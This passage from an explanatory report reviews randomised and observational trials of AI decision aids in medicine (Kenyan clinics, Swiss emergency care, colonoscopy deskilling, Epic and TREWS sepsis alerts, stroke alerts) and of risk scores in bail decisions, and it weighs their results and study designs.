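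Officers also made limited use of the red alerts. The physicians reviewed 1,000 of them and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Officers followed it fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians thought the officer's response was justified in 28% of cases. Ignoring good advice seems to have been a bigger problem than accepting bad advice, since only about 4% of the advice was unsafe or inappropriate.

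Better records did not clearly improve patients' outcomes. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool multiplied the odds of failure by 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

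The adjustment reverses the direction of the difference because the trial randomised officers rather than patients, and the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, the raw failure rates mix the effect of the tool with differences between clinics.

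The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. If the model did prevent five failures per 1,000 patients, it would cost about $8 per failure prevented, not counting software and staff, so it could be worth paying for even though this trial was too small to confirm the benefit.

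An earlier study in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covered 39,849 visits. Agweyu and colleagues report that an almost identical tool reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment there. Fewer errors may still make little difference to patients within two weeks, because many primary care patients recover whatever the officer does. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions.

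### A list of diagnoses in Swiss emergency departments

The Swiss trial tested Isabel Pro, an older program that is not a language model. It takes a patient's symptoms and lists diseases to consider (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025, *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*). Four emergency departments alternated between periods with and without the program in 2022 and 2023. The 1,204 patients had problems with many possible causes, such as abdominal pain, fainting or an unexplained fever.

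The researchers recorded whether, within 14 days, the patient died, needed unplanned care or received a different diagnosis, and whether anyone admitted to a ward moved unexpectedly to intensive care within a day. At least one of these happened to 18% of patients in each group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.96, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.30, so the intervention could have caused moderate benefit or harm.

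Nurses reminded doctors to use the program, and doctors used it for 519 of the 559 patients in the periods when it was available, so lack of use can't explain why they didn't benefit. The program was meant to widen the range of diagnoses, but it had no noticeable effect on the range doctors wrote down. They recorded no alternative to their main diagnosis for 79% of patients with the program and 78% without it.

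Hautz and colleagues suggest that the program could correct only errors of reasoning, which are the only kind doctors can make on written cases. In an emergency department, a doctor may also make a mistake because an interruption kept them from asking the crucial question. Senior doctors also discussed every case in both groups, and they may have caught mistakes that the program could have prevented.

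The outcome also measured diagnosis only roughly. Specialists examined a sample of patients who had one of these setbacks and found a missed chance to make the right diagnosis in 54% of them. If that rate held for everyone with a setback, about 10% of all patients had both a setback and a missed chance. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall of five percentage points, so the program would have had to prevent about half of those missed chances. The title of the University of Bern's *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses* is therefore too broad for a trial of one program that predates current language models.

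### Polyps that experienced doctors already find

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Adenomas are polyps that can turn into cancer, and the usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of software that draws a box around possible polyps on the screen. The trial included 914 patients at five German practices and ten doctors with more than ten years' experience.

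The doctors found an adenoma in 34.5% of patients with the software and 32.9% without it. The interval for the difference runs from 4.5 percentage points worse to 7.7 better. It excludes the nine-point improvement the researchers had planned to detect, but not a smaller one that would still matter. They estimate that confirming a difference as small as the 1.6 points they saw would take more than 6,000 patients in each group.

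Experienced doctors may have had little room to improve. The researchers had expected a detection rate of about 25% without the software, according to heise online's *Colonoscopy study*. The gain was 5.9 points for the four doctors with the lowest rates and 0.9 for the others, but the estimate is too uncertain to show a real difference between the groups. The software may also have drawn attention to the least important growths. With it, 74% of the adenomas that doctors found were under 6 millimetres, compared with 61% without it, and the total number was almost the same.

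Results from other trials vary. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports that experienced Danish doctors found adenomas in 59.9% of patients with a different system and 47.3% without it, although the assignment was only partly random. In *Clinical Evaluation of PolyDeep, A Computer-Aided Detection System*, experts examined 240 patients twice and found that the first examination had missed 21.3% of adenomas with the software and 18.1% without it, which is not a significant difference. A pooled analysis of 44 trials found that the share of patients with a detected adenoma rose from 36.7% without such software to 44.7% with it. The German result is therefore evidence against a large benefit for experienced doctors in private practice, but it does not show that such software never helps.

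### Unaided skill after using a model

To catch a model's mistakes, doctors must still be able to find a polyp or tumour without it. A study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised in Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), raised the worry that they may lose this ability. Four centres introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and then used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

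If the software caused this, doctors detected adenomas in six fewer patients for every 100 unaided examinations because of it. But the study was observational. The patients in the two periods differed, for example in the share who were women, and adjusting for recorded differences may not have removed the effects of unrecorded ones. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. They also don't make clear whether all the unaided examinations in the second period were chosen at random. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so any additional growths the doctors missed may have been mainly less dangerous ones.

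In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had such software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
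| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the periods before and after doctors had the software. The less experienced doctors improved only while they had it. But the study can't rule out a loss like the one in the Polish study. For experienced doctors, the interval extends to odds 0.76 times as high as before, which would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%. The phases also came in a fixed order, so other changes over time could have hidden an effect.

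The evidence on whether doctors lose skill is therefore inconclusive, and it covers only one procedure. Lost skill would matter a great deal in an arrangement such as MASAI's, where a single radiologist must find the cancers that the software scored low. It would also bias trials in which the same doctors work with and without a model, because a decline in their unaided skill makes the model look more helpful than it is. Hospitals could check for such a decline by having doctors do a random share of examinations without the model and tracking what they find.

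### Fixed jobs and open-ended advice

The trials differed in how the model's output could affect what happened next.

| Trial | The model's output | Next step | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Risk score and marks | A rule set the number of readers | 44% less reading, interval cancers non-inferior |
| LungIMPACT | Flag on suspicious X-rays | A rule put them first | Faster reports, no faster diagnosis |
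| German colonoscopy | Box around possible polyps | The doctor looked and decided | No significant gain |
| AI Consult | Comments on diagnosis and treatment | The officer was free to ignore them | Better notes, no clear gain for patients |
| Isabel Pro | List of possible diseases | The doctor was free to ignore it | No gain |

It is partly true that models work when a fixed rule gives them a defined job and fail when they only advise. A rule ensures that the model's output changes something, because nobody has to be persuaded. The software in MASAI removed second readings and the software in LungIMPACT moved X-rays up the queue, whatever the radiologists thought. In Kenya, most of the good advice had only part of its possible effect.

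A rule can guarantee a change only in the step it controls. LungIMPACT's rule worked as intended, but patients waited just as long because reporting was not causing the delay. MASAI's rule directly saved radiologists' time, which was one of the aims.

The trials also had to meet different standards. MASAI's model reduced work, so its trial needed to show only that women did not fare much worse. AI Consult added something to each visit, so its trial needed to show that patients fared better. The ratio for interval cancers in MASAI was 0.88 (interval 0.65 to 1.18), and the ratio for treatment failure in Kenya was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08). AI Consult would also have passed if the Kenyan researchers had set MASAI's 20% margin in advance. Nobody should choose a margin after seeing the data, but much of the difference between the successful trial and the disappointing one comes from what each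 was designed to show.

The outcomes also differed in how closely they depended on the model's task. A tumour that a radiologist misses is much more likely to appear later as an interval cancer, while a better treatment plan from an officer makes less difference to a patient whose cough would have cleared up anyway.

None of these trials tested the same model both with a fixed rule and as advice only, so they can't show how much the rule contributed. Penda Health could test this by randomly assigning some clinics to have a second officer review each case after a red alert, while the others keep the alert as advice. The second officer would need the power to reject the advice, since about one red alert in 25 was unsafe or inappropriate.

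## Alerts in working hospitals, false alarms and lost treatment time

Sepsis is a hard case for an advisory model because late treatment and needless treatment both do harm. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But giving antibiotics to patients without sepsis exposes them, for no benefit, to the risk of kidney damage, resistant bacteria and *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that causes severe and sometimes fatal diarrhoea.

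### From score to first dose

Several staff must act before a sepsis alert leads to treatment. A nurse measures the patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure and enters them in the record, and the laboratory adds blood results. When the model's score crosses the hospital's threshold, an alert goes to a nurse or doctor, who examines the patient. If sepsis seems likely, the doctor orders blood cultures and antibiotics, a pharmacist releases the drug and a nurse sets up the drip.

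Some of the delay comes before any alert. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from the second version of its Epic Sepsis Model in the first hour unless a blood count is back. At the University of Michigan, Wong and colleagues found that 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it before the model had a usable score.

The alert may then wait for someone to see it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes two emergency departments in Houston where the warning appears only when a doctor or nurse opens the patient's chart. Sending the alert to a person can be faster. The hospital in *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* first sent alerts to its telephone service and later to nurses' mobile phones, and the time from triage to diagnosis fell after each change.

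A hospital can also add a test after the alert and before antibiotics are given. *Impact of a Sepsis Quality Improvement Initiative on Clinical and Operational Outcomes* describes an 800-bed hospital in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, with one alert at triage and another that uses the Epic score. Since August 2023, doctors there have been able to respond to an alert by ordering a blood test that rates sepsis as unlikely, possible or probable. This may spare some patients needless antibiotics, but patients who do have sepsis wait for the result before treatment.

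### Warnings that follow the doctor

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model came out in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it thoroughly. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

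Doctors had also promptly treated most of the sepsis patients the model caught. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose antibiotics were late, or one in every 38 patients it flagged. Epic had reported much better accuracy. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

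In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found a deeper problem in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
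| Before those criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of stays, so an alert in the last row was no more informative than picking a patient at random.

A model can look accurate and still be useless if it warns doctors about sepsis they already suspect. In an invented case, a doctor sees a feverish, confused patient at 2:00, suspects sepsis, and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The orders enter the record, and the model's score crosses the threshold at 2:15. At 2:55 a blood result completes the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation would credit the model with a warning 40 minutes early, but the doctor had acted 15 minutes before the warning. The first version of the real model used antibiotic orders as an input, and in 85% of the sepsis cases in Kamran's study, a sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. University of Michigan's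 *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspects that the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

The last row may somewhat understate the model's performance, because an earlier cutoff leaves it with fewer test results. The most common first sign of treatment was an order for lactate, a blood test that doctors also use when they do not suspect sepsis. When Kamran and colleagues discarded only the scores after the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUC was 0.55, which is still poor.

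In Houston, Ostermayer and colleagues found that half of the first version's alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and reported benefits for patients.

A randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland gives that reply some support. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues reported in 2022 that when an Epic alert also went to an emergency department pharmacist, patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, versus 3.0 hours under usual care. A late or weak warning can still save time if the doctor already suspects sepsis but nobody has prepared the antibiotics.

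### The second version

The second version outperformed the first on every measure in the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026. They also compared it with the doctors, taking a doctor's first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as the moment the doctor recognised sepsis. Among the cases the model caught, its median lead over the doctors ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta to 7.1 hours at Michigan. Excluding scores from after that first order lowered the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03, so the second version seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than the first did.

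Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Boston-based Mass General Brigham health system, without showing the scores to staff. At one threshold, it caught 82% of sepsis cases with a median warning of 3.4 hours, and 11% of its alerts were correct. Discarding scores after the first culture or antibiotic order did not change the AUC, but discarding those after the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore still come from doctors' behaviour.

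A few hours' warning is also less impressive if the official start of sepsis comes late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition Epic used to train the second version. A model that warns 3.4 hours before that point could still warn later than these clinicians would like. But the clinicians were reading prepared summaries, and doctors on a busy ward may notice the same signs much later.

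Another problem is that the definition counts a patient as infected only if someone orders both a culture and antibiotics. If a false alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose kidneys are failing for another reason, the patient may meet the definition, and the alert will then count as correct. Patients whose sepsis nobody treats never count as missed cases. Wong and colleagues collected their data while staff were receiving alerts, so they could not rule out that some false alerts were counted as correct, although sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived. Neither their study nor Dutta's measured whether the alerts saved lives.

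### Alert fatigue

People who receive many false alarms start to ignore them, which is called alert fatigue. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to check 21 to 35 of the second version's alerts to find one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. If each check took five minutes, finding one case would take 105 to 175 minutes of staff time. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the first version's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

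Dismissing an alert means judging it to be wrong, while ignoring it means never considering it. If one alert in seven is right, a perfect doctor would dismiss the other six after seeing the patients. A high dismissal rate therefore does not prove fatigue, but a low rate of acknowledgement suggests that many alerts got no attention. Hospitals should record whether anyone examined the patient, and how many dismissed patients later turned out to have sepsis.

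Staff also have reasons to distrust alerts besides the number of alarms. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of staff views, found that some disliked complicated systems and could not see how the software reached its answer. They valued predictions more when alerts came with specific actions to take.

Hospitals can reduce false alarms by muting further alerts about a patient for some hours, but this can also hide a correct alert. For example, a patient might arrive at noon with a racing pulse from pain and trigger a false alarm. A nurse finds no infection, and the software mutes alerts until eight. If the patient develops sepsis at five, the score rises again but the staff get no alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute on their Boston data, the hour-by-hour AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. A better mute would end early if the score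 rose well above its earlier level or the patient's blood pressure dropped.

### What prompt confirmation shows

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning tool from Johns Hopkins University, got much more attention from staff. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a community hospital where TREWS replaced a simple rule that produced a pop-up whenever a patient had two general signs of inflammation and one of organ failure. With TREWS, a doctor or other qualified clinician opens the alert, reviews the evidence and confirms or dismisses the suspicion of sepsis. Katharine Henry and colleagues reported in 2022 that clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated.

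In a companion study, Roy Adams and colleagues followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert no clinician confirmed in that time. After adjusting for recorded differences, they found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

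Nobody assigned patients to prompt or late confirmation, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. As Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes, an alert may go unanswered because the team is small or overwhelmed, and such a team may also give worse care. In the invented example below, the risk of death is 10% on a quiet ward and 20% on a busy one, however quickly staff confirm the alert.

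| Ward | Confirmed promptly | Died | Alert waited | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 80 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Busy | 40 | 8 | 60 | 12 |
| Total | 120 | 16 (13.3%) | 80 | 14 (17.5%) |

Mortality appears to be about a quarter lower when alerts are confirmed promptly, but only because more of the patients with prompt confirmation were on the quiet ward. Adjusting for how ill patients are would not remove this bias, because the wards differ in staffing.

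Clear-cut cases could have a similar effect. Doctors can quickly confirm sepsis and choose the right drug for a patient with a high fever and obvious pneumonia, while a patient whose only symptom is confusion may be harder to diagnose and treat. Henry's finding that confirmed patients got their first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner has the same weakness, because a doctor who confirms sepsis has usually just decided to treat it. The bias could run the other way if doctors hurry to the sickest patients, but the 18.7% probably overstates the benefit.

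Both groups had TREWS, so the comparison does not show how patients would have done without it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* overstates the evidence by describing the study as a trial that showed reduced mortality.

### Alerts compared with no alerts

The largest randomised trial of a sepsis alert, SCREEN, tested a rule that anyone can work out at the bedside. The alert went off when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that the trial covered 60,055 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. Every ward started without the alert, and researchers switched it on for one group of wards after another, in random order. This design, called a stepped wedge, helps separate the effect of the alert from changes that would have happened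 anyway.

Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports that significantly fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days on wards with the alert, with an adjusted risk about 15% lower. But *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* reports that patients on those wards also had more *C. difficile* infections and needed dialysis more often. Changes in antibiotic use may explain both increases, though the trial could not confirm it. If they do, some patients were harmed by treatment they did not need.

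SCREEN suggests that weak models are not the only reason sepsis alerts fail. Its three-sign rule is much cruder than Epic's model, and part of the benefit may have come from communication between nurses and doctors after an alert.

A smaller randomised trial in Thailand tested an alert that used machine learning. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour of arrival with the alert, compared with about 60% without it. The gap narrowed from 8.3 percentage points at one hour to 5.5 at three hours, so some of the patients treated sooner because of the alert would have got antibiotics anyway.

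Other studies are favourable but harder to interpret. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found 19% lower mortality with alerts. *Digital innovation in healthcare* used the records of 718,000 English patients and found that the odds of death fell by 5% to 12% after hospital trusts introduced sepsis screening. However, mortality had already been changing, and after the researchers allowed for that trend, the fall was significant in only two of the three trusts.

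### Stroke alerts that start the work early

Some strokes happen because a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Doctors can pull the clot out with a catheter, in a procedure called thrombectomy. The longer the artery stays blocked, the more brain tissue dies. Traditionally, a radiologist reads the scan and then calls a neurologist, who then calls the team that performs the procedure.

Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested software that lets these steps overlap. It checks the scan for a blocked artery and alerts the whole team by phone, on average within five minutes of the scan and well before anyone has read it. Team members can then view the images on their phones and message each other while they prepare.

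The trial was another stepped wedge, at four Houston-area hospitals in 2021 and early 2022. The hospitals started using the alerts in random order, except that the academic hospital went last to give its many trainees time to prepare. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the alerts cut the time from arrival to the start of the procedure by 11.2 minutes (95% interval 4.2 to 18.2). The median had been 100 minutes. Nearly all the time saved was after the scan, as one would expect if the alerts helped people coordinate. The software did not significantly change how soon patients got clot-dissolving drugs.

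After 90 days, 42% of patients treated with the alerts could live independently, compared with 32% of those treated without them, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. Mortality fell from 31% to 13%, far more than 11 minutes could plausibly explain. The researchers had no clear explanation, though fewer patients in the later group had a blockage in the internal carotid artery, one of the more dangerous sites. Staff may also have worked faster because they knew colleagues could see the alerts and the discussion.

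The trial counted only patients who had the procedure, so it does not show how often the software called in a team unnecessarily, or whether patients whose clots it missed waited longer for a specialist because there was no alert.

Newer studies have similar results but weaker designs. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, found faster treatment among 222 patients at one hospital after it introduced the software in July 2020. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care* describes a similar study of 262 patients, in which times were 15 minutes shorter at the main stroke centre and 37 minutes shorter for transfers from smaller hospitals after the software was introduced. Hospitals are always trying to cut these times,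 partly because their certification as stroke centres depends on them, so these before-and-after differences may include the effects of other improvements.

### Acting first or checking first

The stroke software can safely alert people before a doctor has read the scan, because a false alarm takes up only some of their time. A specialist still looks at the images before anyone inserts a catheter. LungIMPACT's software was also faster than the radiologists, but it did not start any of the later steps.

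Hospitals could divide the response to a sepsis alert in the same way. As soon as the score crosses the threshold, a nurse could examine the patient, take blood for cultures and lactate, and put in a drip line while a pharmacist prepares the antibiotic. Meanwhile, a doctor would decide whether to give it. If the preparation takes 15 minutes and the doctor decides within that time, the doctor's review doesn't delay treatment.

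When the check takes longer, the choice between reviewing alerts first and treating everyone immediately depends on how ill the patients are and how reliable the alerts are. Suppose 1,000 patients have sepsis with a 15% risk of death, and the software also raises 6,000 false alerts, about the ratio in Boston. If an hour's delay raises the risk of death by 4% in relative terms, from 15% to 15.6%, an hour's review leads to six more deaths. Treating everyone immediately avoids those deaths but gives 6,000 people unnecessary antibiotics. Counting deaths alone, and assuming the reviewer makes no mistakes, review is better if the antibiotics would kill more than one in 1,000 of the people who don't need them. With a 15-minute review, the figure is one in 4,000.

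Now suppose the alerts are for patients whose blood pressure is collapsing. Half of the alerts are right, the risk of death from sepsis is 40%, and each hour's delay in treatment raises that risk by a tenth, to 44% after the first hour. If doctors spend an hour reviewing each alert before treating, 40 more patients would die for every 1,000 with sepsis, while 1,000 patients without it would avoid unnecessary antibiotics. Waiting would be better only if the antibiotics killed more than one in 25 of the patients who didn't need them, which is far more than anyone would expect, so treatment should start while the doctor checks.

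The 4% figure is uncertain, because studies of treatment delay can have the same biases as the TREWS comparison. But it would have to be badly wrong to change the policy for a patient in shock. For a stable patient with a weak alert, a doctor should check before the first dose. If the doctor has not responded within, say, 15 minutes, the alert should go to someone else, because an unanswered alert otherwise has the same effect as a decision not to treat.

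If treatment starts before the check, a doctor should review the patient within an hour or so and again when the culture results arrive, usually a day or two later, and stop the antibiotics if there is no sign of infection. The hospital should name the person responsible for that review when treatment starts, or the drugs may continue because nobody has the job of stopping them.

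## Bail decisions with a risk score

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home, and on what conditions. If the defendant is released, the court learns within months whether they missed a hearing or faced a new charge. Courts wait longer to learn whether their other decisions about people were correct, but even bail outcomes take much longer to learn than a sepsis diagnosis, which doctors can usually confirm or rule out within days.

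Bail also has an unusually narrow legal aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a large American city where bail judges may consider a fact about a defendant only if it bears on the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again, so a bad prediction there is close to a bad decision. Courts also hear thousands of bail cases and often rotate judges through them, which gives researchers something close to random assignment of cases to judges.

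Findings about bail don't automatically apply to sentencing. Judges also weigh punishment and deterrence when they sentence, so a judge who departs from a risk score may not be making a mistake.

### A trial by odd and even case numbers

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered new cases in sequence, and court staff gave the judge a printout only if the number was even. The printout showed the defendant's scores on the Public Safety Assessment, the criminal history behind them, and the recommendation derived from the scores using the Decision-Making Framework. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that prosecutors could not steer cases into one group because only the clerk knew the pending numbers.

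In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family and time in the area. The judges were technically court commissioners, but most published analyses call them judges.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The table, based on counts from their preprint, shows how often the judge's choice matched the tool's recommendation.

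| Tool recommended | Judge chose | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| All cases | | 943 | 948 |

The judge disagreed with the tool in 30% of the cases decided without the score and in 24% of those decided with it. When they disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient than the tool in both groups. Seeing the score therefore changed some decisions, but it did not significantly reduce the judge's errors.

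### Counting errors that nobody can see

A false positive here means requiring cash bail from someone who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. We can't observe these cases directly because we don't see what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond, which is known as the selective labels problem. Early counts from Imai and colleagues show how randomly providing the score to judges gets around this problem.

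| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 | 202 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 | 503 |
| Cash bail | 238 | 243 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

The top row contains the false negatives. The false positives are among the cash bail cases but can't be identified. Case numbers split defendants at random, however, so both groups should contain the same share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. With the score, 53.1% of all defendants got a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 52.4% without it. The share of defendants who got cash bail but would have committed no crime on a signature bond must therefore have been about 0.7 percentage points lower with the score, though nobody knows what it was in either group.

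False negatives also fell, from 22.4% to 21.3%, so total errors fell by about 1.7 points. The margin of error on these raw counts is about seven points either way. The result isn't evidence that the score helped, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

The method assumes that the printout affected defendants only through the judge's decision. Defence lawyers saw it too and could have told their clients, though this probably changed few people's behaviour. More seriously, judges may have learned from the printouts which facts the tool counted, and then given those facts more weight in cases without a printout. That would make the score look less influential than it was.

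Comparing the judge with the tool alone is harder, because the trial never let the tool decide. Among cases without the score, the outcome under a signature bond is known for the 195 people who got one against the tool's recommendation, but not for the 89 who got cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had.

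In the best case for the tool, none of the 89 would have committed a crime, and it would have spared them all. Even then, it would have produced more false positives than the judge unless at least 106 of the other 195 (54%) went on to commit a crime. Only 30% of everyone with a signature bond in that group did so. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool automatically would have produced substantially more false positives, with no significant difference in false negatives.

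Whether that makes the tool worse overall depends on how bad someone considers each error. The judge's unaided decisions were clearly better for anyone who thinks unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. In the threshold formula, that means requiring cash bail only above a 64% risk. For someone who thinks the new crime is worse, it is unclear from these data which decisions were better, although the tool was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried.

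They also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024. It too was harsher than the judge and would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. A newer model might use those inputs better, but it still wouldn't have the information the judge heard at the hearing.

Perhaps judges should see the score only in some cases. Under the researchers' best rule, judges would see it only for defendants with a violence flag and relatively high scores on the other two scales. The rule would have lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

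### The trial's final results

The interim data cover about 40% of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, with two years of follow-up. Ben-Michael and colleagues published their accuracy analysis in September 2025 but still used the interim data.

The final report confirms that the score influenced decisions. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, which is high, 45% got a signature bond when the judge saw the score and 58% when the judge did not. But the share of all defendants who committed a new crime did not differ significantly, at 28% when the judge saw the score and 27% when the judge did not. The score also made no significant difference to violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

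Judges may have become more consistent. In their interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) found that the type and amount of bail varied less when judges saw the printout. This consistency is fairer only if the people who now get the same bail are alike.

One of two tentative explanations Griffin and colleagues offer for the lack of benefit is that the tool did not sort defendants well in Dane County. People there with high missed-court scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. The tool's new-arrest score separated defendants much better in New Mexico. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, though, because high-scoring defendants in Dane County may have spent longer in jail and so had less chance to miss court or reoffend.

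The other explanation is that cash bail changed few defendants' behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. Suppose the score leads a judge to require cash bail from 13 more people in every 100, as it did for those with a new-arrest score of 5. If 5% of those 13 respond to bail, the change prevents less than one offence per 100 defendants. Even a much better predictor could not have achieved much by guiding this decision.

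### Sixty-two judges and a local algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scored defendants from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for defendants who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations. They released more than half of the people it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

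Every judge saw the model's risk score, so the study compares judges who saw the score with the model alone. It cannot show whether judges would have done better or worse without the score.

A judge may override the tool because she is more lenient than its designers, or because she thinks a particular defendant is safer than the score implies. Only the second reason is a claim to predict better. To test that claim, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

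1. They matched the algorithm to the judge. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the comparison is with a rule that releases the 80 with the lowest scores.
2. They estimated how many of those 80 would have missed court or faced a new arrest, including the ones whom judges had detained. Judges rotated through shifts, so each should see a similar mix of defendants. Suppose one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants, of whom 12% get into trouble, and another releases 90%, of whom 13% do. Extending that line to a judge who releases everyone gives 14%.
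3. They repeated this at many cutoffs and compared each judge's results with the algorithm's. They then corrected for chance, because a judge with few cases can look good or bad by luck.

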